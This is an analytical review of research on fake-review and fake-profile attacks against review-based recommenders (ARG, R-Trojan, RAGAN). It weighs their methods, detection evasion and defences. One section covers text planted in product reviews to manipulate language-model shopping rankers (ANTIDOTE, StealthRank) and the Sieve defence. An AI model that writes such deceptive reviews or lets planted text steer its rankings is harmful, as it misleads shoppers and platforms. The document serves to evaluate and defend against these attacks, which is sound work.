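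$$\mathrm{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(s_j \mid s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})\right)$$

If a language model assigns the words of a four-word review probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the review's perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, each word was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words.

A perplexity score depends on the model used to compute it as much as on the text. Chiang and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on reviews, and genuine reviews of musical instruments scored 6.9. Jin and colleagues also used GPT-2, and their unaltered product descriptions scored about 30. Yang and colleagues used GPT-Neo. These scores can't be compared across studies, so a tester should score genuine and fake reviews from the same category with the same model. Even then, low perplexity means only that the wording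 is predictable, which doesn't show whether a detector would miss the review.

### What 3 per cent means for one product

The Musical Instruments data has 1,429 users, so an attack size of 3 per cent is 43 fake profiles. If each writes about seven reviews, the average for real users, the attack adds about 300 reviews, which is also roughly 3 per cent of the data. But every fake profile reviews the target item, so that item gets 43 fake reviews, while the average item has only 11.4 reviews.

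| Attack size | Fake profiles | Share of reviews, average target | Share of reviews, target with five genuine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7 | 38% | 58% |
| 1% | 14 | 55% | 74% |
| 3% | 43 | 79% | 90% |
| 5% | 71 | 86% | 93% |

At 3 per cent, the average target ends up with almost five times as many reviews as before, and about four in five are fake. If its genuine ratings averaged 4.0 stars, its new average is 4.8. A recommender would very likely respond to that change, and platform staff would have a good chance of noticing such a rapid increase in reviews.

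The percentage also means something different on a real platform. The data set keeps only users and items with at least five reviews each, which makes it small and dense. Tan and colleagues report that before this filtering, the category had 338,967 users, 83,025 items and 499,730 reviews. A 3 per cent attack would then require 10,169 accounts, while the 43 profiles in the laboratory test would be about 0.01 per cent of users. But the average item in the full data has six reviews, so 43 fake ones would make up an even larger share of its reviews.

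A percentage of users therefore describes an attack poorly by itself. A test report should also give the number of fake accounts and their share of the target's reviews. The filtering also leaves out products with fewer than five reviews. The tester should include these if the recommender can handle them.

### Separating the words from the stars

A fake profile adds both a rating and a review text, so if the target item rises, the rating alone may have caused it. To separate the two effects, the tester repeats the attack with the same accounts, ratings, filler items, dates and seeds, and changes only the text. Each version in the table guards against a different mistake.

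| Text in the fake profiles | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| None | That the words promoted the item, when the added ratings did |
| Genuine reviews of other items with the same star rating | That a description of the target mattered, when any text of that tone would do |
| Plain machine text, written without feedback from a recommender | That optimising the text mattered, when any chatbot's review would do |
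| Optimised text | That the recommender is safe, because ordinary text had no effect |

Suppose HR@10 is 0 without an attack, 0.30 with ratings alone, 0.31 with other items' reviews, 0.34 with plain machine text and 0.42 with optimised text. The ratings then account for most of the damage. The text adds 0.12, of which 0.08 comes from the optimisation. A study that reported only the 0 and the 0.42 would make optimised reviews look far more powerful than they are.

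Inserting reviews borrowed from other items also tests whether fake text works by crowding out genuine text. A recommender that processes a limited number of words per item may drop some of the real reviews, including critical ones, when 43 new ones are added. The target's prediction can then rise regardless of what the new reviews say about it. For another comparison, Chiang and colleagues insert a copy of a genuine five-star review of the target to test whether a machine-written review is more effective than a satisfied customer's words.

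Blank reviews can give misleading results in the version without text, as they can in an audit of the text alone. Gu and colleagues instead used random numbers with the same overall distribution as the features of real reviews, but these numbers may not correspond to anything a person could write. If the two methods give similar hit ratios, the tester can be more confident in the result.

Some attacks optimise the ratings and text together. The tester should then reuse the optimised attack's ratings in every other version, or the comparison will change both the ratings and the text. R-Trojan's published experiments have this problem. Yang, Yao and colleagues compare it with attacks that have no text and also generate ratings differently, and they do not run R-Trojan's ratings without the reviews. They credit the reviews with its higher hit ratios, even on three recommenders that use no text.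 On those recommenders, the reviews could have helped only indirectly, by influencing the ratings the attack generated.

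## Testing with single generated reviews

Chiang and colleagues presented the first generative model built to attack review-based recommenders, the Attack Review Generator (ARG), at the KDD data-mining conference in 2023. ARG adds one fake review of a target item at prediction time, without a star rating and without retraining the recommender. The experiment therefore directly tests how a review's wording affects predictions, although a real attacker would normally post a rating too.

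### How ARG learns to write

ARG starts from BART, a language model that takes in one text and writes another. Chiang and colleagues pre-train it on groups of genuine reviews of the same item. They hide one review, give BART the others, and train it to write the hidden one. This teaches it to write an ordinary review of a product from other customers' reviews, but they have not yet trained it to write one that changes a prediction.

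The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and receives a numerical reward for each. This suits the task because there is no collection of successful attack reviews to imitate, and the attacker has only the recommender's predictions to learn from. The reward for a review *S* is

$$R(S) = \mathrm{PS}(S) + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PPL}(S)} + \mathrm{Rel}(S)$$

PS is the prediction shift. PPL is the review's perplexity under GPT-2. Typical wording has lower perplexity, which raises the reward. Rel is the review's average word overlap with the item's existing reviews, and rewarding it discourages text that could describe any product.

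At each training step, ARG writes two reviews of the same item. It picks the words of *S* partly by chance, and for the comparison review *S*\* it always takes the likeliest next word. It then changes its settings θ in the direction

$$\left(R(S) - R(S^*)\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(S)$$

If *S* scores 0.8 and *S*\* scores 0.6, the difference is positive and the wording of *S* becomes more likely, whereas it becomes less likely if *S* scores lower than *S*\*.

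Another loss, with the same weight as the reinforcement learning, adds product detail to the reviews. A separate program sorts the vocabulary into 15 aspects, such as quality, appearance and ease of use, and estimates how much of a review concerns each one. The loss penalizes ARG when its review covers different aspects from the genuine review it most resembles.

This requires a lot of feedback from the recommender. If 1,000 users have not rated an item, comparing one pair of reviews requires 2,000 new predictions, and training repeats the comparison for many items. Yang and colleagues left ARG out of their tests of RAGAN because ARG targets predicted ratings rather than top-ten lists.

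### How far one review moves the predictions

Chiang and colleagues attacked three recommenders. DeepCoNN predicts ratings from review text alone. NRCMA also represents each user's and item's identity as a list of numbers, and uses attention to combine these with the text. RMG combines the text with a graph of which users reviewed which items. The data were Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and office products, and Yelp reviews. The table gives the range of average prediction shifts, in stars, across the four data sets. Each test had 500 target items.

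| Recommender | ARG | Copied five-star review | TextBugger | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN | 0.23–0.43 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02–0.04 |
| NRCMA | 0.05–0.09 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.04–0.06 |
| RMG | 0.04–0.19 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.08 |

The copied review is a genuine five-star review of the same item, picked at random. TextBugger and HotFlip are older attacks that edit such a copy. TextBugger inserts, deletes or replaces characters and words, while HotFlip swaps a word or two for similar words that raise the predicted rating more. In one example, HotFlip changed "nice" to "perfect" in a review of a presentation book, which increased the shift in the predicted rating from 0.009 to 0.012 stars. ARG is less constrained because it writes the whole review.

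Chiang and colleagues attribute the difference between recommenders to how much each one relies on text. DeepCoNN uses only text, while NRCMA and RMG also use identity numbers, which stay the same until the next training run and keep the prediction near its old value. Sachdeva and McAuley's results support this explanation, since bias terms also made a recommender less sensitive to its text.

But reliance on text can't be the whole explanation, because the copied and edited reviews shifted NRCMA's predictions more than DeepCoNN's on all four data sets. DeepCoNN's design probably explains the rest. It keeps only the highest value of each text filter, so adding a copy of a review already in the item document leaves almost every feature unchanged. To shift the prediction, a fake review needs a phrase that triggers a filter more strongly than anything already there, and reinforcement learning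 gave ARG many attempts at finding one.

This also makes the copied review an easy attack to beat. A new five-star review by a real customer, or a review by BART after pre-training but before any reinforcement learning, would be a fairer comparison. Chiang and colleagues report neither. Their results show that optimised text can change a recommender's output, but not how much of that change an ordinary chatbot review would have caused.

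The study also gives no hit ratios, so it doesn't show how many users would have seen the promoted items. The shifts are still easy to interpret for DeepCoNN, because only the target's reviews change and the model isn't retrained. Rival products therefore keep their old predictions, and the whole shift is a gain over them.

The effect may be larger for new products. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a site with one malicious reviewer, where users choose what to rate partly based on the displayed average ratings. The damage was greatest when an item had few honest reviews. The simulation has ratings but no text, so it is only indirect evidence about ARG, though a fake review also makes up more of an item's text when there are few others.

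### Effect, fluency and relevance

The text that moves a recommender most may not look like a review. To measure this trade-off between influence and realism, Chiang and colleagues trained versions of ARG with different rewards. These are the results for DeepCoNN and musical instruments.

| Training goal | Prediction shift | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction shift only | 0.670 | 150.3 | 0.081 |
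| Shift and fluency | 0.619 | 6.9 | 0.198 |
| Shift, fluency and relevance | 0.391 | 8.3 | 0.253 |
| All three, plus product detail | 0.363 | 7.0 | 0.262 |
| Genuine reviews, for comparison | – | 6.9 | 0.179 |

ARG's reviews of a guitar nut, the small slotted bar that spaces the strings, illustrate these results. With prediction shift as the only reward, ARG produced a string of words such as "perfect", "love" and "awesome" without forming sentences. Adding the fluency reward produced grammatical praise that would suit any product. With the relevance reward, the review mentioned the nut, the guitar and the sound. With the detail loss, it also said that the nut was sturdy and easy to set up. The string of words raised the predicted rating by 0.67 stars, and the finished review raised it by 0.39.

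Software could easily screen out the string of words. The filter in *SCI-Defense* (2026), a defence for language models that rank products, computes perplexity in windows of ten tokens and uses the highest value, so a long normal passage cannot hide a burst of odd text. Such a filter would find little to flag in ARG's finished reviews, which had lower perplexity than genuine ones in ten of the twelve combinations of recommender and data set. This is weak evidence of quality, however, because the GPT-2 model that measured the perplexity had also supplied the fluency reward.

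In this case, making the review fluent reduced the attack's effect by about 0.05 stars, and keeping it on topic reduced the effect by a further 0.23. Chiang and colleagues report the same comparison for five other cases, where the pattern was different.

| Recommender and data | Shift only | With fluency | With fluency and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN, instruments | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.391 |
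| DeepCoNN, Yelp | 1.222 | 0.207 | 0.233 |
| NRCMA, instruments | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.077 |
| NRCMA, Yelp | 0.319 | 0.102 | 0.095 |
| RMG, instruments | 0.155 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| RMG, Yelp | 0.119 | 0.046 | 0.064 |

Outside the top row, making the reviews fluent reduced the shift by 41 to 83 per cent. Making them relevant as well made little further difference, and in three cases the shift grew. Readable reviews generally move these recommenders much less than unreadable ones, except with DeepCoNN on musical instruments, where fluency reduced the shift only a little.

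Even the 0.23-star loss from requiring relevance may partly reflect imperfect training. Based on the sum of the reported averages for that case, the fluent reviews trained without the relevance reward would score about 0.96 under the three-part formula (0.619 + 0.146 + 0.198), while the reviews trained to maximise that formula scored only about 0.76. ARG therefore had not found the reviews that score highest under the formula, and a better-trained generator might stay on topic and lose less of the effect.

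Some later evidence suggests that text can be fluent without losing much of its effect. *StealthRank* (2025) also balances effect against fluency, and with its settings tuned for high fluency, the target product still reached an average rank of 1.1. However, it optimises product text for language models that rank products, which are a different kind of recommender.

### Human ratings and a detector

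Chiang and colleagues asked 53 people recruited at a university, 12 of whom had research experience in language processing or deep learning, to rate reviews of six products from each domain. For each product, they scored three reviews from 1 to 5: a copied genuine review, one written by ARG without the detail loss, and one written by the full ARG.

| Review | Fluency | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
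| Copied genuine review | 4.00 | 3.47 |
| ARG without detail loss | 3.94 | 3.56 |
| Full ARG | 4.03 | 3.98 |

ARG's reviews were about as readable as real ones, and the full version seemed more informative. This is plausible, since ARG combines points from several customers' reviews and many genuine five-star reviews are short. But nobody asked the raters whether a review was fake. Readers can suspect a review even if they find it fluent and informative, so the study does not show that shoppers would be fooled.

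They ran 500 reviews of each type through an open-source detector built to recognise text written by GPT-2. The table gives the percentage of musical-instrument reviews that the detector classified as human-written.

| ARG's target | Shift only | With fluency | With relevance | Full ARG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.8% |
| NRCMA | 12.4% | 25.2% | 39.2% | 45.0% |
| RMG | 15.4% | 19.8% | 31.8% | 42.0% |

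The detector wrongly flagged 31.4 per cent of genuine reviews. If ten of 1,000 reviews were ARG's attacks on DeepCoNN, it would flag about eight of them, along with some 311 genuine reviews. No platform could delete reviews on that basis. The test does show that ARG's text differed measurably from real text, most of all where the attack was strongest. Little can be inferred from it about better detectors or newer generators, because the detector was made for GPT-2 and ARG's text came from BART.

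Chiang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to classify ARG reviews, and it labeled 49 of 50 human-written. When they showed it an ARG review beside a genuine one, it labeled both human-written in 46 of 50 pairs. A detector that labels nearly every review human-written would produce the same figures, so these results are better evidence that the 2023 chatbot was a poor detector than that the reviews were convincing.

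### Training the recommender to resist

An operator can use the same generator for defence through adversarial training. Chiang and colleagues generated attack reviews for every item in the training data, mixed them with the item's genuine reviews, and retrained the recommender to predict the real ratings. Because the generated praise appears for good and bad products alike, the recommender learns to ignore it when predicting ratings.

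They trained four hardened versions of each recommender, one on reviews from each of ARG's four reward settings. They tested every version against all four kinds of ARG review, copied reviews, TextBugger and HotFlip. The table shows the worst result across all these combinations, and the result of the full ARG attack on a recommender trained on the same kind of review.

| Recommender | Smallest reduction, instruments | Smallest reduction, Yelp | Full ARG shift, instruments, before and after |
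|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN | 51% | 66% | 0.363 → 0.005 |
| NRCMA | 92% | 88% | 0.084 → 0.001 |
| RMG | 61% | 71% | 0.091 → 0.030 |

Accuracy did not suffer. The average squared error never rose by more than 0.001 on either data set.

The tests therefore include attacks that the recommender was not trained on, and the protection mostly carried over. The weakest result came from a version of DeepCoNN that was trained on fluent reviews and tested on the strings of praise words, which still shifted its ratings by 0.326 stars, about half the original effect. Training on the strings themselves eliminated that shift and reduced the effect of the full ARG attack from 0.363 to 0.0003 stars, probably because the words to which DeepCoNN gives too much weight are most concentrated in the strings. An operator could also catch the strings with a perplexity filter.

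A more serious gap is that Chiang and colleagues report no test in which the attacker retrains ARG against the hardened recommender. The original attack searched for wording that the recommender overvalued. Removing one set of words may not stop a new search from finding another, and an attacker with the same unlimited access could run that search. Wang and colleagues call for defences that keep adapting as attacks change, which in practice would mean alternating attacks and training until new attacks gain little.

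The experiment also didn't test whether a hardened recommender still responds to new, honest reviews, as it should when, for example, customers have just discovered a defect. Hardening might have made it stop responding to these reviews too. Unchanged accuracy doesn't rule this out, because review text often adds little to accuracy. An auditor could check by inserting genuine later reviews and comparing how much they shift the recommender's output before and after hardening.

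*Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024), which studies how to promote items by rewriting their descriptions, also calls adversarial training a promising defence but leaves testing it to future work.

### Adding text for a language-model ranker

The recent experiment most similar to the ARG experiment targeted a language model. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied shopping agents that fetch a list of products and then have a language model rank them using product data and reviews. They collected 2,085 products in 20 categories from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao, with an average of 63 reviews per product and 52 products per list. The target product was whichever one the model had ranked last.

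The attack appended a sentence to a share of the target's existing reviews, without adding a new review or changing the rest of the input. In one version, the sentence was praise that mentioned no feature of the product. This raised the target's rank on both models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and the rise grew with the share of reviews that carried the praise. These much newer models share the weakness to generic enthusiasm that ARG exposed in DeepCoNN.

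In a stronger version, a language model invented specific claims about the target product. The table shows how many places the product rose when 20, 60 or 100 per cent of its reviews contained such claims.

| Model and defence | 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no defence | 13 | 28 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5, Sieve | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5, no defence | 18 | 33 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5, Sieve | 12 | 14 | 16 |

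For a product with 63 reviews, even the 20 per cent setting alters about 13 of them, so these figures do not show the effect of a single review. An ordinary account holder also cannot edit other people's reviews. The closest an attacker could come is to post a dozen or more new ones, which platform staff would notice more easily.

In Sieve, Hou and colleagues' defence, a language model extracts from the reviews only claims that link a concrete feature to an observation, such as that the motor is quiet. It discards general praise and merges claims that mean the same thing. The ranking model then receives a list of which claims occur, but not how often, so fifty reviews that praise the quiet motor count the same as one. Against empty praise in every review, the full defence, which includes Sieve, held the target's rise to two places. When Hou and colleagues removed the merging step, the target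 rose 13 places on GPT-5.5 and 17 on Qwen3.5.

Repeating a claim therefore gains the attacker little, but a false claim still counts once. Sieve does not check whether claims are true, so the target rises by 10 to 16 places even with the defence. Sieve would probably let through part of ARG's finished reviews, dropping the declarations of love for the guitar nut but keeping the statement that it is sturdy.

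Sieve raised the number of tokens the system processed for each recommendation from about 87,000 to 150,000, and the time from 20 to 23 seconds. An operator could reduce these increases by preparing the lists of claims in advance, but each list would then leave out any review posted since its last update.

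## Testing with complete fake profiles

ARG added a single review to an already trained recommender. A seller with several accounts could instead have each one rate and review a range of products, then wait for the platform to retrain. One research group has published two attacks of this kind, R-Trojan and its 2025 successor, RAGAN. In one of RAGAN's tests, a product that had been in no genuine user's top ten recommendations reached the top ten for a third of them after the attack added about seven fake profiles.

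### R-Trojan, the forerunner

*Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* describes R-Trojan as having three parts, and RAGAN keeps all three. A generator writes the fake profiles, a surrogate recommender estimates how well they promote the target, and a detector classifies profiles as real or fake.

The generator starts from the rating histories of real customers. It skips anyone who has already reviewed the target and gives priority to people who have rated many products, especially products similar to the target. To promote a guitar stand, for example, it would imitate a guitarist. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, turns each history into a slightly different one. R-Trojan keeps the filler items whose reconstructed ratings are closest to the originals and gives the target the top rating.

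GPT-2 then writes a review for each rating. Yang, Yao and colleagues had trained it further on genuine reviews, each labelled with a topic (the product's name) and a sentiment (a word for the number of stars). The generated reviews were often poor. One three-star review that Yang and colleagues reprint calls a restaurant's sushi the best in the area.

### How RAGAN writes its reviews

RAGAN replaces GPT-2 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and does not train it further. Instead, it gives the model three genuine reviews as examples each time. To find them, it looks for products whose photographs resemble that of the product being reviewed, then for reviews of those products with the same star rating. It gives priority to reviews that closely match the product description and takes no two from the same customer.

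RAGAN also picks a style at random for each review, from ten categories that include formality, emotion, dialect and type of customer. Yang and colleagues added the examples and the styles because reviews written from generic examples tended to be generic, for instance praising an amplifier for being powerful and having many features. They expected specific details to help the recommender match the target with more users, and varied details to make the fake profiles harder to recognise as a group.

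### The two-level optimisation

The attacker wants fake profiles that work on a recommender trained on those same profiles. Every change to the profiles therefore changes the recommender too, so the problem has two levels. If *M* is the genuine data and *M̃* the fake data, the upper level is

$$\min_{\tilde M}\; \lambda\, L_{\text{trans}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{imper}}$$

and the lower level trains the surrogate's settings Θ and the detector's settings Φ on the combined data:

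$$\Theta = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{\text{surrogate}}(M \cup \tilde M), \qquad \Phi = \arg\max_{\Phi} L_{\text{detector}}(M \cup \tilde M)$$

The first term of the upper level measures how far the target *t* is from users' top-ten lists, according to the surrogate:

$$L_{\text{trans}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{u}\;\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top ten of } u} \big(e^{\hat r_{u,v}} - e^{\hat r_{u,t}}\big)\Big)$$

Here the predictions run from 0 to 1. Suppose Alice is the only user, the ten items on her list each have a prediction of 0.9, and Eve's book has a prediction of 0.5. The loss is then 2.21. If the fake profiles raise the book's prediction to 0.8, the loss falls to 1.21.

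The second term is the average of log(1 − *y*) over the fake users, where *y* is the detector's estimate of the probability that a user is genuine. This term falls as the detector gives the fake users a higher probability of being genuine. The weight λ is 0.5, so both goals count equally.

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The generator produces a set of fake profiles with ratings and reviews.
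2. The surrogate, DeepCoNN++, trains on the genuine and fake data together.
3. The detector trains to separate the fake users from the genuine ones.
4. The generator adjusts its settings to lower the combined loss.

RAGAN repeats this for 20 rounds. The method resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a detector improve by competing, but RAGAN also uses feedback from the surrogate.

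Gemini's settings are frozen, so the fourth step changes only the autoencoder that produces the ratings. ARG learned which words raised a prediction, but RAGAN has no way to do this, and its text changes only when the ratings or filler items change. The number of stars hardly matters to the recommender under attack, because RAGAN follows R-Trojan's data preparation, which converts every fake rating to a 1 before the recommender receives it. For a recommender that doesn't use text, a fake profile is therefore just a list of items, and the optimisation can influence it only by choosing which filler items appear beside the target.

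### Results by attack size

Yang and colleagues tested both attacks on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and car products, and on a sample of Yelp reviews. The table gives HR@10 on DeepCoNN. Without an attack, HR@10 was zero on all three data sets.

| Data | Attack | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical Instruments | R-Trojan | 0.122 | 0.192 | 0.399 |
| Musical Instruments | RAGAN | 0.332 | 0.405 | 0.562 |
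| Automotive | R-Trojan | 0.081 | 0.123 | 0.276 |
| Automotive | RAGAN | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.462 |
| Yelp | R-Trojan | 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.200 |
| Yelp | RAGAN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.260 |

An attack size of 0.5 per cent is about 7 profiles on Musical Instruments, 15 on Automotive and 8 on Yelp, and 3 per cent is 43, 88 and 48. RAGAN's advantage over R-Trojan is largest for the smallest attack on Musical Instruments, where it reached almost three times as many users. On Yelp it reached about one and a half times as many at 0.5 per cent and 1.3 times as many at 3 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute Yelp's greater resistance to its larger size and density.

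The paper doesn't give the number of target items or training runs, but the results suggest there was one of each. Every hit ratio for Musical Instruments is a whole number of users divided by 1,378, to within one unit in the fourth decimal place. For example, 0.5624 is 775 users and 0.3316 is 457. Averages over several targets or runs would almost never all fit this pattern. The Yelp figures fit it too, with 1,544 users, except for two of R-Trojan's results.

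The Musical Instruments dataset has 1,429 users, but the hit ratio covers only 1,378 of them. The other 51 are presumably the target item's genuine reviewers, which would make it more than four times as popular as the average item. About one in eight of its reviews would then be fake at the 0.5 per cent attack size, and a little under half at 3 per cent. It's surprising that such a popular item was in nobody's top ten before the attack, since an item ranked at random would have been in the top ten of about 15 of the 1,378 users.

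A result from one item and one run is hard to generalise because an attack's effect varies with the target item and the random initialisation of training.

### Where in the list the target appears

The average credit per hit can be turned into a typical list position. If every hit were at the same rank *r*, then

$$r = 2^{\,\mathrm{HR}/\mathrm{NDCG}} - 1$$

When RAGAN attacks DeepCoNN on the Musical Instruments dataset at the 3 per cent attack size, HR@10 is 0.562 and NDCG@10 is 0.202, so the target item typically ranks about sixth when it reaches the top ten. At 0.5 per cent, it typically ranks between ninth and tenth. On Yelp, it ranks that low even at 3 per cent.

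DeepCoNN uses the same document for an item whichever user it is predicting for, which may explain why so many hits are in tenth place. If its predictions differ little between users, many people get nearly the same list. A product that just reaches tenth place then does so for hundreds of users, and a slightly lower score would remove it from all their lists. In that case the hit ratio could change greatly between training runs.

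The next table compares recommenders on Musical Instruments at 3 per cent. WRMF is a form of matrix factorization, NCF uses a neural network, and LightGCN uses a graph of which users rated which items. None of the three uses review text. The random attack and Leg-UP add only ratings, and Yang and colleagues report no results for either attack on the two review-based recommenders.

| Recommender | Uses text | Random | Leg-UP | R-Trojan | RAGAN | RAGAN's typical position |
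|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | No | 0.265 | 0.468 | 0.553 | 0.631 | 2nd |
| NCF | No | 0.150 | 0.244 | 0.338 | 0.421 | 2nd |
| LightGCN | No | 0.060 | 0.144 | 0.186 | 0.257 | 3rd |
| DeepCoNN | Yes | – | – | 0.399 | 0.562 | 6th |
| DeepCoNN++ | Yes | – | – | 0.584 | 0.744 | 8th |

The attack had the highest hit ratio on DeepCoNN++, as expected, because the surrogate has the same design. But it also reached more people on WRMF than on DeepCoNN, and put the product much higher on their lists, although WRMF cannot use the text of reviews.

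### What happens without each part

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of RAGAN and repeated the attack. The table gives HR@10 for Musical Instruments at 3 per cent, with R-Trojan for comparison.

| Version | WRMF | NCF | LightGCN | DeepCoNN | DeepCoNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAGAN | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.257 | 0.562 | 0.744 |
| Half the training data | 0.578 | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.521 | 0.716 |
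| No retrieved examples | 0.558 | 0.353 | 0.197 | 0.406 | 0.608 |
| No surrogate (λ = 0) | 0.467 | 0.261 | 0.141 | 0.302 | 0.437 |
| R-Trojan | 0.553 | 0.338 | 0.186 | 0.399 | 0.584 |

Limiting the attacker to half the data weakened the attack the least, and the attack still beat R-Trojan when R-Trojan had all the data. A platform therefore gains little protection by hiding half of its reviews from outsiders. The experiment doesn't show what an attacker could do with only a few pages of reviews collected by hand.

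Removing the surrogate weakened the attack the most. On DeepCoNN, the hit ratio fell to 0.302 on Musical Instruments and from 0.260 to 0.085 on Yelp. This version still had Gemini's reviews, with examples and varied styles, yet it did worse than R-Trojan with GPT-2's clumsy reviews. Feedback on which filler items to choose evidently mattered more than how well the reviews were written.

Yang and colleagues did not test RAGAN with only the varied styles removed. They also report no results without the detector, which would show how much of its effect the attack loses by making fake profiles look genuine.

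### Does better text explain the gain?

Yang and colleagues conclude that high-quality reviews are critical to RAGAN's success on every kind of recommender. Part of their evidence is that the hit ratio fell when they removed the retrieved examples, a change that directly affects only the text.

WRMF, NCF and LightGCN use only ratings, so any benefit of the text has to come through the ratings. The surrogate trains on the fake reviews, so different reviews change its predictions, which guide the autoencoder's choice of filler items. Richer reviews might make the surrogate's feedback more accurate and so lead to better filler items. If so, the text would help only in preparing the attack, and the attacker could post the resulting ratings without any reviews and promote the product just as well on these three recommenders.

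If text also had a direct effect, removing the examples should weaken the attack more on recommenders that use text. This happened on Musical Instruments, where the hit ratio fell by 14 to 16 percentage points on the two DeepCoNN versions and by 6 to 7 points on the other three recommenders. The Yelp results are less clear. The hit ratio fell by 12 points on DeepCoNN++ but by only 3 on DeepCoNN, compared with 6 on WRMF.

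The comparison with R-Trojan also fits poorly with the idea that better prose explains the gain. RAGAN without examples differs from R-Trojan mainly in using Gemini instead of GPT-2, which Yang and colleagues describe as a large improvement in the writing. With DeepCoNN on Musical Instruments, this change increased the number of users from 550 to 560, and adding the retrieved examples brought in another 215. On Yelp, each step added about 3 percentage points. The examples may have helped because they contained wording that the recommender had already learned to associate with similar products, rather than because they made the reviews more convincing to a person.

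Chance could account for some of these differences. The ablation results all point the same way, but the five recommenders in each row were probably attacked with the same fake profiles. If one training run happened to find good filler items, the hit ratio would rise on all five, so the five results aren't independent tests.

Gains of this size could also come from other differences between the attacks, without any text. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Leg-UP, whose training procedure R-Trojan follows, and tested it with two surrogates on Amazon ratings of tools and home-improvement products. The table gives HR@10 for three of the six recommenders attacked.

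| Recommender under attack | Surrogate: IAutoRec | Surrogate: SVD++ |
|---|---|---|
| UAutoRec | 0.004 | 1.000 |
| Slope One | 0.230 | 0.416 |
| SVD | 0.717 | 0.734 |

None of these models uses reviews. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of surrogate usually made little difference, as with SVD here. On UAutoRec, however, the attack reached almost nobody or everybody, depending on the surrogate. In another test on the same products, increasing the number of fake profiles from 38 to 64 lowered the hit ratio from 0.562 to 0.523. A larger attack should not do worse, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

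R-Trojan's lead over Leg-UP is therefore weak evidence that text helps the attack. Leg-UP normally uses WRMF as its surrogate and copies real customers picked at random. R-Trojan uses DeepCoNN++ and copies customers with similar tastes to the target's likely buyers. Either difference could have helped R-Trojan even against a recommender that uses only ratings.

Gu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the review text. They ran six simple rating attacks on two review-based recommenders, once with random numbers in place of review features and once with reviews from R-Trojan's text generator. Across three Amazon data sets, the reviews never lowered HR@10, but the largest gain was only 0.0066, equivalent to fewer than six of the 880 users in the pet-supplies data. Because these attacks used unoptimised ratings, the experiment does not test whether reviews help an attacker choose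 better ratings.

DeepCoNN is an uncertain test of the value of text, because Tan and colleagues found it more accurate without reviews than with the heavily shortened ones they used. Sachdeva and McAuley suspect that complex review-based models overfit, meaning that they memorise details of small data sets instead of learning general patterns. An overfitted recommender might respond strongly to a few added reviews only because it was trained on too little data.

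Yang and colleagues report no control that changes only the reviews while keeping RAGAN's final ratings and filler items. The version without examples doesn't isolate the effect of the reviews, because training with different text also changed the filler items. They also give no hit ratios for WRMF, NCF and LightGCN before the attack, so their results show that RAGAN did better than other attacks on these models, but not how much of the hit ratio the attack caused.

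### Evidence that the profiles look genuine

Yang and colleagues call RAGAN's profiles highly inconspicuous. Their main evidence is a set of plots in which each dot is a user and the fake users are scattered among the real ones. To place the dots, RAGAN's own detector turns each profile into a list of numbers, and a method called t-SNE reduces each list to two coordinates while trying to keep similar users close together.

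The generator was trained to fool this same detector, so the overlap mostly shows that the training worked. A different detector might use features that the generator never learned to imitate. Flattening the data can also hide differences, because two groups that overlap on a page may be easy to separate in the original numbers. Yang and colleagues don't report how many fake users even their own detector caught.

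They argue that existing detectors focus on ratings and are inadequate for profiles with text, so they did not use an independent one. But RAGAN's profiles also contain ratings, which such a detector can examine regardless of the text. Lin and colleagues ran an outside detector on Leg-UP, and it found 36 per cent of the fake users in a set of film ratings, although they describe the attack as virtually undetectable. In much sparser ratings of car products, it found under 2 per cent. When they removed Leg-UP's own detector from the training, the share found in the film ratings rose to 46 per cent. Training against one detector therefore helped Leg-UP evade another that was not used in training, but the outside detector still found many of the fake users in the film ratings.

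Wang and Du (2025) extended Leg-UP in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* and chose two outside detectors that could also be run on RAGAN's ratings. One starts from a few known fake accounts and treats accounts that rated the same items as more suspicious. The other looks for outliers in measures such as each user's number of ratings and average rating. Wang and Du also point out that RAGAN doesn't generate personal attributes for its users. On a platform that records age or occupation, the attacker would have to add these separately, and the added details could conflict with the ratings or reviews.

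The other evidence of stealth is that RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than R-Trojan's under the language model GPT-Neo, meaning their wording was more predictable. But predictable wording can itself be a sign of machine writing.

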